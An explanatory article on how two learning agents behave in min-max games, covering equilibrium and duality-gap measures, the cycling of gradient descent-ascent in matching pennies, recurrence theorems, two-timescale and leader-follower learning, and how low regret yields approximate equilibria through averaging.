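# Convergence and approximate equilibria when two learning agents play a min-max game

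## Min-max games, equilibrium and what it means for learning to converge

In a min-max game, one player tries to lower a score and the other tries to raise it. One player's gain is the other's loss, so game theorists also call it a zero-sum game. Chess and two-player poker are examples. In machine learning the players are usually neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and both keep learning while they play. Unlike a program learning a fixed task, each player has a target that moves whenever the other player changes, so it is not obvious that the two will ever settle, or that the result will be useful if they do.

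### Matching pennies

The standard small example is matching pennies. Each player secretly turns a penny to heads or tails, and both reveal at the same time. If the pennies match, the min player pays the max player 1, and if they differ, the max player pays the min player 1. The score is what the max player receives, so it is +1 or −1.

A player who chooses predictably can be exploited. For example, a min player who always shows heads loses every round to an opponent who notices. A player can avoid this by tossing the penny fairly, which gives an average score of 0 whatever the other player does. A policy is a player's rule for acting, and game theorists call it a mixed strategy when it includes chance.

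Suppose the min player shows heads with probability p and the max player with probability q. The pennies match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting the probability that they differ gives the average score, and it simplifies to (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Now let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. These are the players' biases towards heads: −1 means always tails, 0 means a fair toss, 1 means always heads. The whole game becomes

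f(x, y) = xy, with x and y each between −1 and 1,

where the min player picks x and the max player picks y.

### Best responses and the value of a game

A best response is the policy that scores best against one fixed opponent. If the min player shows heads with probability 0.6, so that x = 0.2, the max player's best response is to show heads every time, for an average score of 0.2. If the min player shows heads and tails equally often (x = 0), the average score is 0 for every y, so every policy is a best response, however lopsided. A player who has found the safe policy therefore gives the opponent no incentive to move towards its own safe policy.

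Suppose one player must announce a policy before the other chooses. Without randomness, the player who announces first loses: the score is +1 if the min player announces heads and −1 if the max player does. With mixed strategies, going first is no longer a disadvantage. If the min player announces x, the max player can make the score |x|, so the min player announces 0. The max player also announces 0 when going first, so the score is 0 in either order.

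In every finite two-player zero-sum game, the highest average score that the max player can guarantee equals the lowest average score to which the min player can hold the max player. Von Neumann proved this minimax theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Each player has a mixed strategy that attains this score (Theorem of the Day, *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*). The score is called the value of the game, and for matching pennies it is 0.

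The same equality holds for any continuous score that is convex-concave, meaning bowl-shaped or straight in the min player's choice and dome-shaped or straight in the max player's, provided that each player's options form a closed, bounded and convex set. The score xy qualifies because it is straight in each variable. Outside this class the equality can fail. Take f(x, y) = (x − y)², with both choices between 0 and 1. A min player who commits first does best at 1/2, which holds the max player to 1/4. A max player who commits first gets 0, because the min player copies the choice. Randomising restores the equality here too, since a max player who picks 0 or 1 by a coin toss averages at least 1/4. But a learner that holds a single setting of its weights cannot randomise over settings in this way. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, warn that when deep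 networks play the game, a solution in the classical sense may not exist.

### Equilibrium, and how far a pair is from it

An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only its own. Other names for it are Nash equilibrium and, in a min-max game, saddle point. In symbols, (x\*, y\*) is an equilibrium if

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for every x and y.

In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is (0, 0). If x is not 0, the max player does best by moving all the way to the matching side, and the min player then does better by switching sides. An equilibrium policy limits how badly its player can do on average, whatever the opponent does. Playing heads and tails with equal probability always breaks even on average, so it gains nothing even against an opponent who always shows heads.

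Training usually gets near an equilibrium at best, so it needs a measure of distance. The exploitability of one policy is how far its worst-case score falls short of the value of the game. In matching pennies a min player with bias x has exploitability |x|, because a well-prepared opponent takes |x| per round where the value is 0. A max player with bias y has exploitability |y|. The gap adds the two:

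gap(x, y) = max over y' of f(x, y') − min over x' of f(x', y).

The value no longer appears in this formula. This is convenient because, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out, computing the value is in general as hard as computing an optimal policy. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Many papers call it the duality gap or NashConv.

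If the min player shows heads with probability 0.6 and the max player with probability 0.5, then x = 0.2 and y = 0. The max player's best reply to x = 0.2 earns 0.2. The min player cannot push the score below 0 when y = 0. The gap is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2, all due to the min player's bias.

The other common measure is the epsilon-equilibrium, a pair from which neither player can gain more than epsilon by changing only its own policy. In the pair just described, the max player could gain 0.2 and the min player nothing, so it is a 0.2-equilibrium. The max player's possible gain is the maximum over y' of f(x, y') minus f(x, y), and the min player's is f(x, y) minus the minimum over x' of f(x', y). The two gains sum to the gap because f(x, y) cancels. Neither gain can be negative, so a gap of at most epsilon implies an epsilon-equilibrium, as Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved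 Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*. Conversely, an epsilon-equilibrium implies a gap of at most 2 epsilon, since each gain is at most epsilon. The gap can reach this bound. With x = 0.2 and y = 1/7, each player can gain about 0.171, and the gap is about 0.343.

Epsilon is also measured in the units of the score. Fasoulakis and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. Scores in matching pennies run from −1 to 1, twice that range, so an epsilon of 0.2 here corresponds to 0.1 on their scale. Some training guarantees also allow the bound to fail with a small probability, delta, which is separate from epsilon.

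### A warning about the word exploitability

Papers differ on whether exploitability means the sum or the average. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses the word for the sum, which is the gap. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, calls the sum NashConv and divides it by the number of players to get exploitability. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also uses the average. The same pair of strategies can therefore have an exploitability of 0.2 in one paper and 0.1 in another. For this reason, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a reproduction of earlier poker results, reports everything as the average.

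Figures for each player can also mislead, because papers differ in which player they assign the gap to. Timbers and colleagues assign each player the shortfall of its own policy, so the 0.2 belongs to the player with the biased penny. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) also splits the gap into one exploitability per player, but defines a player's share as what that player could gain by deviating. The 0.2 then belongs to the player with the fair penny, though the total is the same.

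Definitions of epsilon-equilibrium also vary. Timbers and colleagues bound the larger of the two shortfalls, while *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback* bounds their sum. The epsilon for the same pair of policies can therefore differ by up to a factor of two, which matters when comparing a theorem in one paper with a measurement in another.

### Self-play, and where people train such games

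Self-play is training an agent against copies of itself, its own past versions, or an opponent that trains at the same time. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, in which each player repeatedly updates its policy and observes payoffs determined by the other player's policy. The players may update simultaneously or in turn.

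Game-playing agents are the best-known products of learning in min-max games. Nguyen and colleagues list the poker programs Cepheus, which came close to solving two-player limit Texas hold'em exactly, and Libratus, which beat top humans at the no-limit version, along with Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis add Go and the strategy game StarCraft II. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces artificial samples, such as images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. In attack and defence, one side searches for inputs that make a model fail while the other learns to withstand them. In debate, a proposal from AI safety, two language models argue against each other in front of a judge. The designers want an equilibrium in each case for much the same reason: it guarantees the agent a minimum result, even against opponents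 it has never faced.

### Four things that may converge

A claim that training "converges" can refer to the score, the average policy, the current policy or the weights.

The score is the least informative measure. In matching pennies, it equals the value of the game whenever either player chooses heads and tails with equal probability, whatever the other does. At x = 0 and y = 1, for example, the score is 0 but the gap is 1. Self-play can completely hide an exploitable strategy. An agent that always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors draws every round against its own copy, so its score always equals the value of the game, but an opponent who plays paper beats it every time. A flat training curve or a steady 50 per cent win rate is therefore no evidence of equilibrium.

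The average policy is the mixture of all policies played so far. To use it, a player picks a past round at random and plays the policy from that round. The average can be excellent even when every policy in it is poor. Suppose the min player shows heads in odd rounds and tails in even ones. Its policy in any given round has exploitability 1, the worst possible, but its average policy approaches a fair coin toss. According to Fasoulakis and colleagues, the older convergence theorems for zero-sum games concern only this average. The difference matters in practice because gradient descent-ascent, in which the min player steps down the slope of the score and the max player steps up it, circles the equilibrium of xy instead of approaching it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) therefore plots separate gaps for the current and average policies of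 the same algorithm.

The current policy is the one the player holds now, and it is usually the one people want to deploy. Theorists call its convergence last-iterate convergence and distinguish it from a weaker best-iterate guarantee, under which the smallest gap seen so far goes to zero. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, a best-iterate guarantee promises that some pair of policies along the way was good, whereas a last-iterate guarantee covers every sufficiently late pair. Even with a last-iterate guarantee, the policies may keep changing. If a game has many equilibria, the players can get ever closer to the set of equilibria while still moving along it. For example, if a game's score is always 0, every pair is an equilibrium, so the policies can change forever with a gap of zero. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, so if the gap goes to zero, the policies converge to that equilibrium.

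Convergence of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is the most demanding kind. If the weights settle, so do the policy and the score, but the policy and score can settle while the weights keep changing. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, give an example with one learner and two actions, where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its weight. Adding the same number to both weights therefore leaves the policy unchanged. With payoffs of −2 and −3 and a bonus for randomness, the best policy takes the actions with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. A common training rule brings the policy to these probabilities, but the weights can grow without limit. Programmers often cap weights to prevent numerical overflow. With a cap of 80, both weights end up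 at 80, and the learner wrongly chooses each action with probability 0.5.

Weights that stop changing don't prove that training has succeeded either, because training can come to rest at points that are not equilibria of the underlying game. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) proves that this can happen in games such as matching pennies when the players control the inputs of a smooth function, much like a network's weights, and the function produces the probabilities of their moves.

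Weights also complicate averaging. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (2020) sets aside guarantees about the average because, it argues, averaging makes little sense when the strategies are network parameters. For example, suppose a player with a single weight w shows heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) and has spent equal time at w = 0 and w = 4. Its average policy shows heads with probability 0.74, but its average weight, 2, gives 0.88. To recover the average policy, the player has to keep both weights and choose between them at random. Flokas and colleagues show that such a distribution over weights recovers the equilibrium in some of the games they study.

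## Why evenly matched learners circle, and what changes when one learns faster

### Gradient descent-ascent on the score xy

Gradient descent-ascent is the simplest way to train both players of a min-max game at once. Each player follows the slope of the score with respect to its own choice, the min player downwards and the max player upwards. For the matching-pennies score f(x, y) = xy, the min player's slope is y and the max player's slope is x. With steps of size s, the pair moves to

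new x = x − sy, new y = y + sx.

In the real game, both biases lie between −1 and 1, and a player who reaches a limit has to stop there. The rule is easier to follow without limits, so we let x and y take any value for now. The only equilibrium is still (0, 0).

Suppose the pair starts at (1, 0) with s = 0.1. The min player faces a slope of 0 and stays put, while the max player moves to 0.1. One step later they are at (0.99, 0.2). They have begun to go round the equilibrium, and they have also moved slightly further away from it. Squaring and adding the new values shows why:

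(x − sy)² + (y + sx)² = (1 + s²)(x² + y²).

The terms −2sxy and +2sxy cancel, so each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + s²), wherever the players are. For s = 0.1, this factor is about 1.005. The players complete a turn around the equilibrium in about 63 steps, and their distance from it doubles in about 140.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With s = 0.01, the distance takes about 14,000 steps to double. If the steps shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the distance levels off at about 1.92 times its starting value. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) reports that the outward drift occurs across a wide family of learning rules, including when the players use different step sizes or different rules. Two runs that start close together also drift apart, which makes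 the outcome of a long run hard to predict.

The players can also take turns. The min player moves as before, and the max player then reacts to the min player's new position:

new x = x − sy, new y = y + s(new x).

Engineers often train pairs of networks this way, because it saves them from keeping a copy of the old weights. The change looks trivial, but it stops the spiral. The min player's move changes x² by −sy(x + new x), and the max player's move changes y² by s(new x)(y + new y). The sum of these is s(new x)(new y) − sxy, which is exactly the change in sxy. It follows that

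x² + y² − sxy

never changes. The players stay on an ellipse, and for small s the ellipse is almost a circle. Starting from (1, 0) with s = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 for ever. They do not escape, and they do not get any closer either.

Bailey and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every bilinear score, one that is linear in each player's choice. For xy, the orbit stays bounded as long as s is below 2. Their condition also allows s = 2, but this seems to be a slip, because the ellipse then becomes two parallel lines. A pair that starts at (1, 0) jumps to (1, 2), then (−3, −4), then (5, 6), and keeps moving outwards.

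As the steps become very small, both versions approach the same smooth motion, in which x falls at rate y and y rises at rate x. The quantity x² + y² then changes at rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, so the path is a circle. Simultaneous steps spiral outward because each step follows the tangent to the circle at the players' current position, and a tangent lies outside the circle everywhere except where it touches.

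### Why neither player catches up

Suppose both players in matching pennies lean towards heads. The min player, who wants the coins to differ, shifts towards tails, while the max player leans further towards heads. Eventually the min player favours tails, and the max player starts to give up its bias towards heads. Until that bias is gone, the min player keeps moving towards tails, so it has a large bias to undo by the time the max player favours tails too. The same thing then happens with heads and tails swapped.

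Every small step improves a player's score against the opponent's current policy, but it also changes the objective the opponent was optimizing.

A program that learns a fixed task doesn't circle, because its error falls with every sufficiently small step, so it can't return to an earlier point. In a game, the score doesn't fall steadily, because the min player lowers it and the max player raises it. On a circle of radius 1, for example, the score xy swings between −1/2 and 1/2. No other function of the players' positions can fall along the whole path either, because it must return to its starting value when the players complete a full turn.

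### The recurrence theorem

The circling is not peculiar to matching pennies, or to gradient descent-ascent. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, proved a general theorem about a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. Under these rules, a player keeps a running total for each of its actions, recording what that action would have earned against the opponent's play so far. It then chooses

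the policy p that maximises (the average of the totals under p) − h(p),

where h, the regulariser, is a penalty for putting too much probability on a few actions. Without the penalty the player would jump to whichever action had the highest total. With it, the policy changes gradually.

Different choices of the penalty h give different well-known rules. If h is the negative of the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness, the rule is multiplicative weights, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its total. If h is half the sum of the squared probabilities, the player uses the policy closest to its list of totals, which is a form of gradient ascent that keeps the probabilities valid.

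The theorem covers finite two-player zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, where both players give every action positive probability. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are examples. If both players use follow-the-regularised-leader in continuous time, their policies return arbitrarily close to their starting point infinitely often. This behaviour, called Poincaré recurrence, occurs from all starting points except a set of zero volume. Policies that keep returning near their starting point cannot converge to an equilibrium elsewhere.

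The two players may use different penalties, and the result also holds for networks of players in which each connected pair plays a zero-sum game. A simple example is multiplicative weights in matching pennies, where (1 − x²)(1 − y²) stays constant, so the players follow closed loops. These loops are nearly circular close to the equilibrium and look like rounded squares near the limits of x and y.

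The proof combines two facts: learning preserves volume, and the players' paths stay within a bounded region.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues measure volume using the differences between a player's totals. In matching pennies, each player has one such number, the total for heads minus the total for tails. How fast it changes depends only on the opponent's policy, because a player's own choice doesn't affect what heads or tails would have earned. If we plot the min player's number horizontally and the max player's vertically, each point's horizontal speed depends only on its height, and its vertical speed depends only on its horizontal position. A small patch of starting points can bend and stretch as it moves, but its area stays the same, as when the cards in a deck slide over one another. An equilibrium therefore can't attract every starting point in the patch, because the patch would have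 to shrink towards a point.

Bailey and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a cat in which each point is a starting pair. Each simultaneous step of size 0.2 enlarges the cat's area by 4 per cent, so after 24 steps it is about 2.6 times as large. Alternating steps distort the cat but preserve its area exactly.

Preserved volume is not enough by itself, since the patch could drift away for ever. If the difference between the totals for heads and tails kept growing, for example, the player's policy would converge to showing heads every time. To rule this out, Mertikopoulos and colleagues find a quantity that stays constant. For each player, take the highest value of the expression that it maximises, and subtract the average of its totals under its equilibrium policy. Then add the results for the two players. The sum changes at the rate

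(what each player earns now) − (what its equilibrium policy would earn against the same opponent), added over both players.

The players' current payoffs sum to zero because the game is zero-sum. The other part also cancels. At an interior equilibrium each player uses all its actions, so these must all earn the same against the opponent's equilibrium policy. That policy therefore yields the value of the game whatever the other player does, and the two players' values are equal and opposite. So the quantity stays constant, which prevents the differences between totals from growing without limit.

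Poincaré's argument then shows that some points in the coloured patch must return to it. The copies of the patch after one unit of time, two, three, and so on all have the same area and lie in a bounded region, so two of them must eventually overlap. If we run both back in time until the earlier one is the original patch, they still overlap, which means that some points from the patch have returned to it. This holds however small the patch is, and a more careful version of the argument extends the conclusion to almost every point.

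If the game has no interior equilibrium, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that play approaches the set of policies that use only actions found in some equilibrium, and keeps moving within that set. The policies are sure to settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. For example, suppose the min player in matching pennies has a third option that always loses 2. No equilibrium uses this option, so its probability falls to zero, and the players then circle as before using heads and tails.

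Learners can circle and still do well by the usual measure of success, which is average regret: how much more a player would have earned per unit of time with the best fixed policy. Under the same dynamics, each player's average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Low regret constrains the average policy but doesn't guarantee that the current policy will settle.

### The game as a mass on a spring

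A weight on a spring without friction moves in the same way as the two players. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, match the two systems term by term. In continuous time x changes at rate −y and y changes at rate x, so the acceleration of x is −x. This is the equation for a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1. The min player's bias is the position of the mass, and the max player's bias, with its sign reversed, is the velocity. The energy is

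½x² + ½y²,

which is half the squared distance from the equilibrium. Conservation of energy means that this distance never changes.

The comparison also explains why the min player does not stop when it reaches the safe policy. A mass on a spring moves fastest as it passes through its resting position. Similarly, x reaches 0 exactly when y is furthest from 0, so the max player's bias then gives the min player its strongest incentive to keep moving.

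Bailey and Piliouras prove that follow-the-regularised-leader has this structure, which physicists call Hamiltonian, in every two-player zero-sum game and in zero-sum networks of players. The sum of a player's past policies acts as position, and that player's running totals act as momentum. Nothing in the rules acts like friction, so energy is conserved. If the game has an interior equilibrium, players who start anywhere else always stay at least some fixed distance from it.

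Discrete steps can make the circling worse. The region of states with at most a given energy is convex, so a line tangent to its edge never enters its interior. Simultaneous updates follow such a line at every step, so they never lose energy, and the players repeatedly come arbitrarily close to the limits of their choices. Alternating updates correspond to leapfrog integration, one of a class of methods that scientists use to compute planetary orbits over long periods because they keep energy nearly constant. Update rules such as extragradient instead angle each step towards the inside of the circle, which makes the current policy converge.

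### What happens at the limits

In the actual game of matching pennies, each player's value must stay between −1 and 1. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) studies alternating updates with such limits. In rock-paper-scissors, they observed two phases. At first the path runs into the limits and loses energy each time. Once it has lost enough energy to fit inside the limits, it stops touching them and circles at constant energy.

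Matching pennies behaves similarly. Suppose the players start at (1, 1) and take alternating steps of size s = 0.1. For ten steps the max player stays at its limit while the min player moves from 1 to 0, and the energy x² + y² − sxy falls from 1.9 to 1. The players then circle near the limits, losing almost no more energy. The gap, which is |x| + |y| in this game, starts at 2 and then varies between about 1 and 1.4. The limits keep the players from drifting outwards but don't move them towards the centre.

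When a game has no interior equilibrium, the discrete path is less orderly than the continuous one. In a random game with three actions per player, Nan and colleagues saw the path keep reaching and leaving the set of policies used in equilibria, even after many steps, and the energy sometimes rose.

Taking turns does help the average policy. Nan and colleagues ran a million steps of size 0.01 on random games with up to 60 actions for one player and 120 for the other. With alternating updates, the average policies approached equilibrium at a rate of roughly one over the number of steps, while simultaneous updates with the same fixed step size failed to converge. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the alternating players' current policies kept cycling.

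### An opponent that always finds a best response

In all these cases, neither player is far ahead of the other. Now suppose the max player is much stronger and answers every move with a best response. In matching pennies, its best response is y = 1 when x is positive and y = −1 when x is negative. The min player therefore faces a slope of 1 to the right of 0 and −1 to the left, which is the slope of |x|.

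Its opponent still changes, but the min player is now descending a fixed function. In general this function is

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y),

the worst score that can follow from x. If the min player starts at 0.95 and takes steps of 0.1, it moves to 0.85, then 0.75, and eventually to 0.05. The next step takes it to −0.05, and after that it alternates between the two. It always stays within one step of 0, and smaller steps bring it closer.

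The max player does much worse, jumping between 1 and −1 each time the min player crosses 0. At x = 0.05 and y = 1, the min player's exploitability is 0.05 and the max player's is 1, the worst possible, so the gap is 1.05. Training has produced a nearly safe min player, which is enough for someone who only wants to deploy that player, but the max player is not useful and the pair is far from equilibrium.

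The improvement depends on only one player making such large jumps. If the players take turns switching to a best response, the min player changes to tails when both coins show heads, the max player follows, the min player goes back to heads, and so on. Both policies are then as exploitable as possible in every round.

Finding an exact best response is often impractical. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) considers a weaker opponent. For every x, this opponent runs a fixed set of search algorithms from scratch, such as several steps of gradient ascent, and plays the best answer they find. The min player knows these algorithms, so it can account for how the answer would change with x. This again gives it a fixed function to descend.

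Fiez and colleagues prove that if each algorithm's answer varies smoothly with x, the min player makes almost steady progress, measured by a smoothed version of that function, and cannot cycle. It reaches a point where the function is nearly flat, even if the original score is not convex-concave. However, a flat point may not be the lowest one, and the result covers safety only against the opponent's particular algorithms.

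That limitation can matter even in matching pennies. Suppose the max player always starts from y = 0.5 and takes ten ascent steps of 0.1, with x held fixed. It reaches y = 0.5 + x, so the min player faces the function x(0.5 + x), which is lowest at x = −0.25, where the score is −0.0625. The min player appears to beat the game's value of 0, but an opponent who always shows tails earns 0.25 against it. The min player has learned to exploit where this opponent starts, which leaves it vulnerable to other opponents.

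### Unequal step sizes

A simple way to make one player stronger is to give it larger steps. On the score xy without limits, this does not produce convergence. If the min player takes steps of size s₁ and the max player takes steps of size s₂, simultaneous updates multiply

x²/s₁ + y²/s₂

by 1 + s₁s₂ each time. Measured this way, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + s₁s₂) per step. Unequal steps stretch the circle into an ellipse, but the players still spiral outwards. With s₁ = 0.001 and s₂ = 0.1, the max player's swings are ten times as wide as the min player's, and both double in about 14,000 steps. Equal steps of 0.01 give exactly the same rate of growth.

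The max player also never gets close to a best response, because none exists when y is unbounded. Whenever x is positive, a larger y is better.

Restoring the limits, which hold both choices between −1 and 1, changes this. With the same two step sizes, the max player quickly reaches one of its limits and stays there until the min player crosses 0. The max player then takes a while to reach its other limit, and the min player overshoots in the meantime. The size of the overshoot follows from the ellipse. The min player ends up swinging between about −0.1 and 0.1, while the max player swings between −1 and 1. In general, the slow player's swings are about √(s₁/s₂) in size, so a ratio of 1 to 10,000 would reduce them to 0.01.

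With limits in place, a player that learns fast enough relative to its opponent comes close to best-responding. The slow player can then barely be exploited, but the fast player remains as exploitable as before.

### Two-timescale learning in games with many states

In two-timescale learning, one player deliberately learns much more slowly than the other. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) proved that this works in zero-sum stochastic games. A stochastic game moves from one state to another, like positions in a board game. In each state, both players choose an action at the same time, and their choices determine a reward and the probability of each next state. The min player tries to minimize the total reward, and the max player tries to maximize it.

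Daskalakis and colleagues cite 1990 results by Anne Condon on a simpler class of these games, in which only one player can act in each state. The players can cycle if both compute best responses in every round, or if both use policy iteration, a standard method for improving a policy against a fixed opponent. But they converge if one uses policy iteration and the other computes a best response.

The learners in the 2020 theorem need much less information. Each observes the state, its own actions and the rewards, but not the opponent's actions. After each complete game, or episode, it estimates the slope of the total reward with respect to its own policy and takes a step. The guarantee requires several conditions:

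- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and each player stores its action probabilities for every state in a table.
- At every step there is some minimum chance that the game will end.
- Both players sometimes act at random. To reach an accuracy of epsilon, the slow player needs a share of random actions proportional to epsilon, and the fast player a share proportional to epsilon².
- Episodes sometimes begin in every state that the players would visit when one of them plays a suitable best response. The longer training takes to reach hard-to-find states, the weaker the bound becomes.
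- The slow player's step size is proportional to epsilon to the power 10.5 and the fast player's to epsilon to the power 6.

Under these conditions, the min player's expected exploitability, averaged over all episodes, is at most epsilon. The number of episodes needed is at most polynomial in 1/epsilon, the numbers of states and actions, and the other quantities above.

This guarantee covers only the slow player, here the min player. The min player's policy from a randomly chosen episode has an expected exploitability of at most epsilon, but the policy from the last episode could be worse. Getting a safe max player as well requires training again with the roles reversed, which doubles the amount of training. Even then, the two safe policies come from separate runs, and the two players may not have been near equilibrium at the same time in either run.

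For an epsilon of 0.1, the formulas require tiny step sizes, about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the slow player and 10⁻⁶ for the fast one, ignoring constants that depend on the game. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize the exponents and expect that others could improve them. The theorem is more useful as evidence that a difference in speed can work in principle than as a guide to choosing step sizes.

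Using different step sizes also requires agreeing in advance on which learner will be slow. This is easy when one developer trains both learners, but harder when the learners belong to competitors. Daskalakis and colleagues leave open whether learners with equal step sizes and no assigned roles can reach equilibrium in these games.

The proof relies on a property called gradient dominance. The total reward in a stochastic game is not convex-concave, but if one player's policy is fixed and exploration reaches all the relevant states, any policy where the other player's slope is nearly zero is close to a best response. The fast player can therefore come close to a best response by following the slope. The slow player then descends an approximation of φ, its worst-case score, and gradient dominance for the slow player ensures that a policy where φ is nearly flat is a good one.

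### Leaders and followers

Giving the players different speeds also gives them different roles. The slow player in effect commits to a policy, and the fast player adapts to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and they call the player who commits the leader and the one who responds the follower. A leader-follower equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium, with the min player as leader is a pair (x\*, y\*) such that

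x\* minimises φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y), and y\* is a best response to x\*.

The leader chooses the strategy that gives it the best result against the follower's most damaging response. Anyone who releases a model that attackers can study is in a similar position, because attackers choose their methods after seeing the model.

Every ordinary equilibrium is also a leader-follower equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. In matching pennies, (0, 1) is a leader-follower equilibrium with the min player as leader, since every policy is a best response to a fair toss. The gap is still 1, because the min player could gain by switching to tails if the max player's policy stayed fixed. This doesn't rule out a leader-follower equilibrium, because the follower would see the switch and respond. A leader-follower equilibrium therefore guarantees the leader's safety but not the follower's.

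Leading is no disadvantage in a convex-concave game with suitable limits on the players' choices. In other games the order can matter, as Fiez and colleagues point out. In the earlier example, where the score is (x − y)² and choices lie between 0 and 1, the score is 1/4 if the min player leads and 0 if it follows. If the players can't randomize, this game has no ordinary equilibrium, but it has leader-follower equilibria in both orders.

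A fast learner also does not always find the best response. Suppose that in this game the slow min player starts at x = 0.4 and the fast max player starts at y = 0.9. The max player follows the slope up to y = 1, and the min player moves towards x = 1. Once x passes 1/2, the best response changes to y = 0, but the slope at y = 1 still points upwards, so the max player stays where it is. The players end up at (1, 1) with a score of 0, which is ideal for the min player only while the max player stays at y = 1. An opponent who chose y = 0 would score 1, the highest score in the game.

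## Averaging past play: how low regret gives an approximate equilibrium

When players' policies circle an equilibrium, their average can be close to it even though no single policy is, because the policies fall on different sides of it. Game theorists relied on this effect decades before anyone trained neural networks against each other.

### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. George Brown proposed the method around 1950. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, according to the history in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026).

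Suppose both players in matching pennies begin with heads, and each repeats its last move when its options look equally good. After that first round, the min player shows tails for 6 rounds, heads for 14, tails for 22, heads for 30 and so on. The max player's runs lengthen in the same way. In every round both players show one side with certainty, so the current pair always has a gap of 2, the largest possible. The average pair has a gap of 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

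The average gap here shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. The classical proofs give a much weaker bound, which shrinks like (1/T)^(1/(m + n − 2)) when the players have m and n actions. With ten actions each, the exponent is 1/18, so halving the bound takes 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

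The conjecture is false. A 2014 counterexample by Daskalakis and Pan needed an adversary to break ties between best responses. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which the gap shrinks no faster than 1/T to the power 1/3. Halving the gap there takes eight times as many rounds, instead of the conjectured four. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the power can be arbitrarily close to zero, again without ties. Karlin's rate does hold in some classes of games, including a generalisation of rock-paper-scissors.

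Fictitious play also does badly against anyone who knows the rule. Its next move is predictable, so a max player can match the min player's coin in every round and win 1 each time. The min player would have lost almost nothing on average against the same sequence of coins by always playing heads or always playing tails. Regret measures the gap between a player's actual loss and the loss from the best fixed choice.

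### From regret to the gap

Suppose the players have used the policies x₁, x₂, …, x_T and y₁, y₂, …, y_T. Each player's regret is its total shortfall against its best fixed policy:

min player's regret = Σ f(xₜ, yₜ) − min over x of Σ f(x, yₜ)

max player's regret = max over y of Σ f(xₜ, y) − Σ f(xₜ, yₜ)

Each sum runs over all T rounds. The comparison ignores the fact that a learning opponent would have reacted to a different policy.

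If we add the two regrets, the score that the players actually produced cancels:

sum of regrets = max over y of Σ f(xₜ, y) − min over x of Σ f(x, yₜ).

Now divide by T. Let x̄ and ȳ be the average policies. Since x̄ plays the policy from a randomly chosen round, its expected score against any y is the average of f(xₜ, y), and the same reasoning applies to ȳ. Therefore

(sum of regrets) / T = max over y of f(x̄, y) − min over x of f(x, ȳ) = gap(x̄, ȳ).

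If both players' average regret goes to zero, their average policies approach equilibrium. When the score is convex-concave, the players can average their choices directly instead of randomising over them. The equilibrium gap is then at most the sum of their regrets divided by the number of rounds, T, because a convex function's value at an average point is at most the average of its values.

The proof requires a zero-sum game because it relies on the players' payoffs canceling. In other games, low regret leads only to a weaker condition called coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action beforehand. Mertikopoulos and colleagues cite an example by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which such an equilibrium uses only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some alternative is always better.

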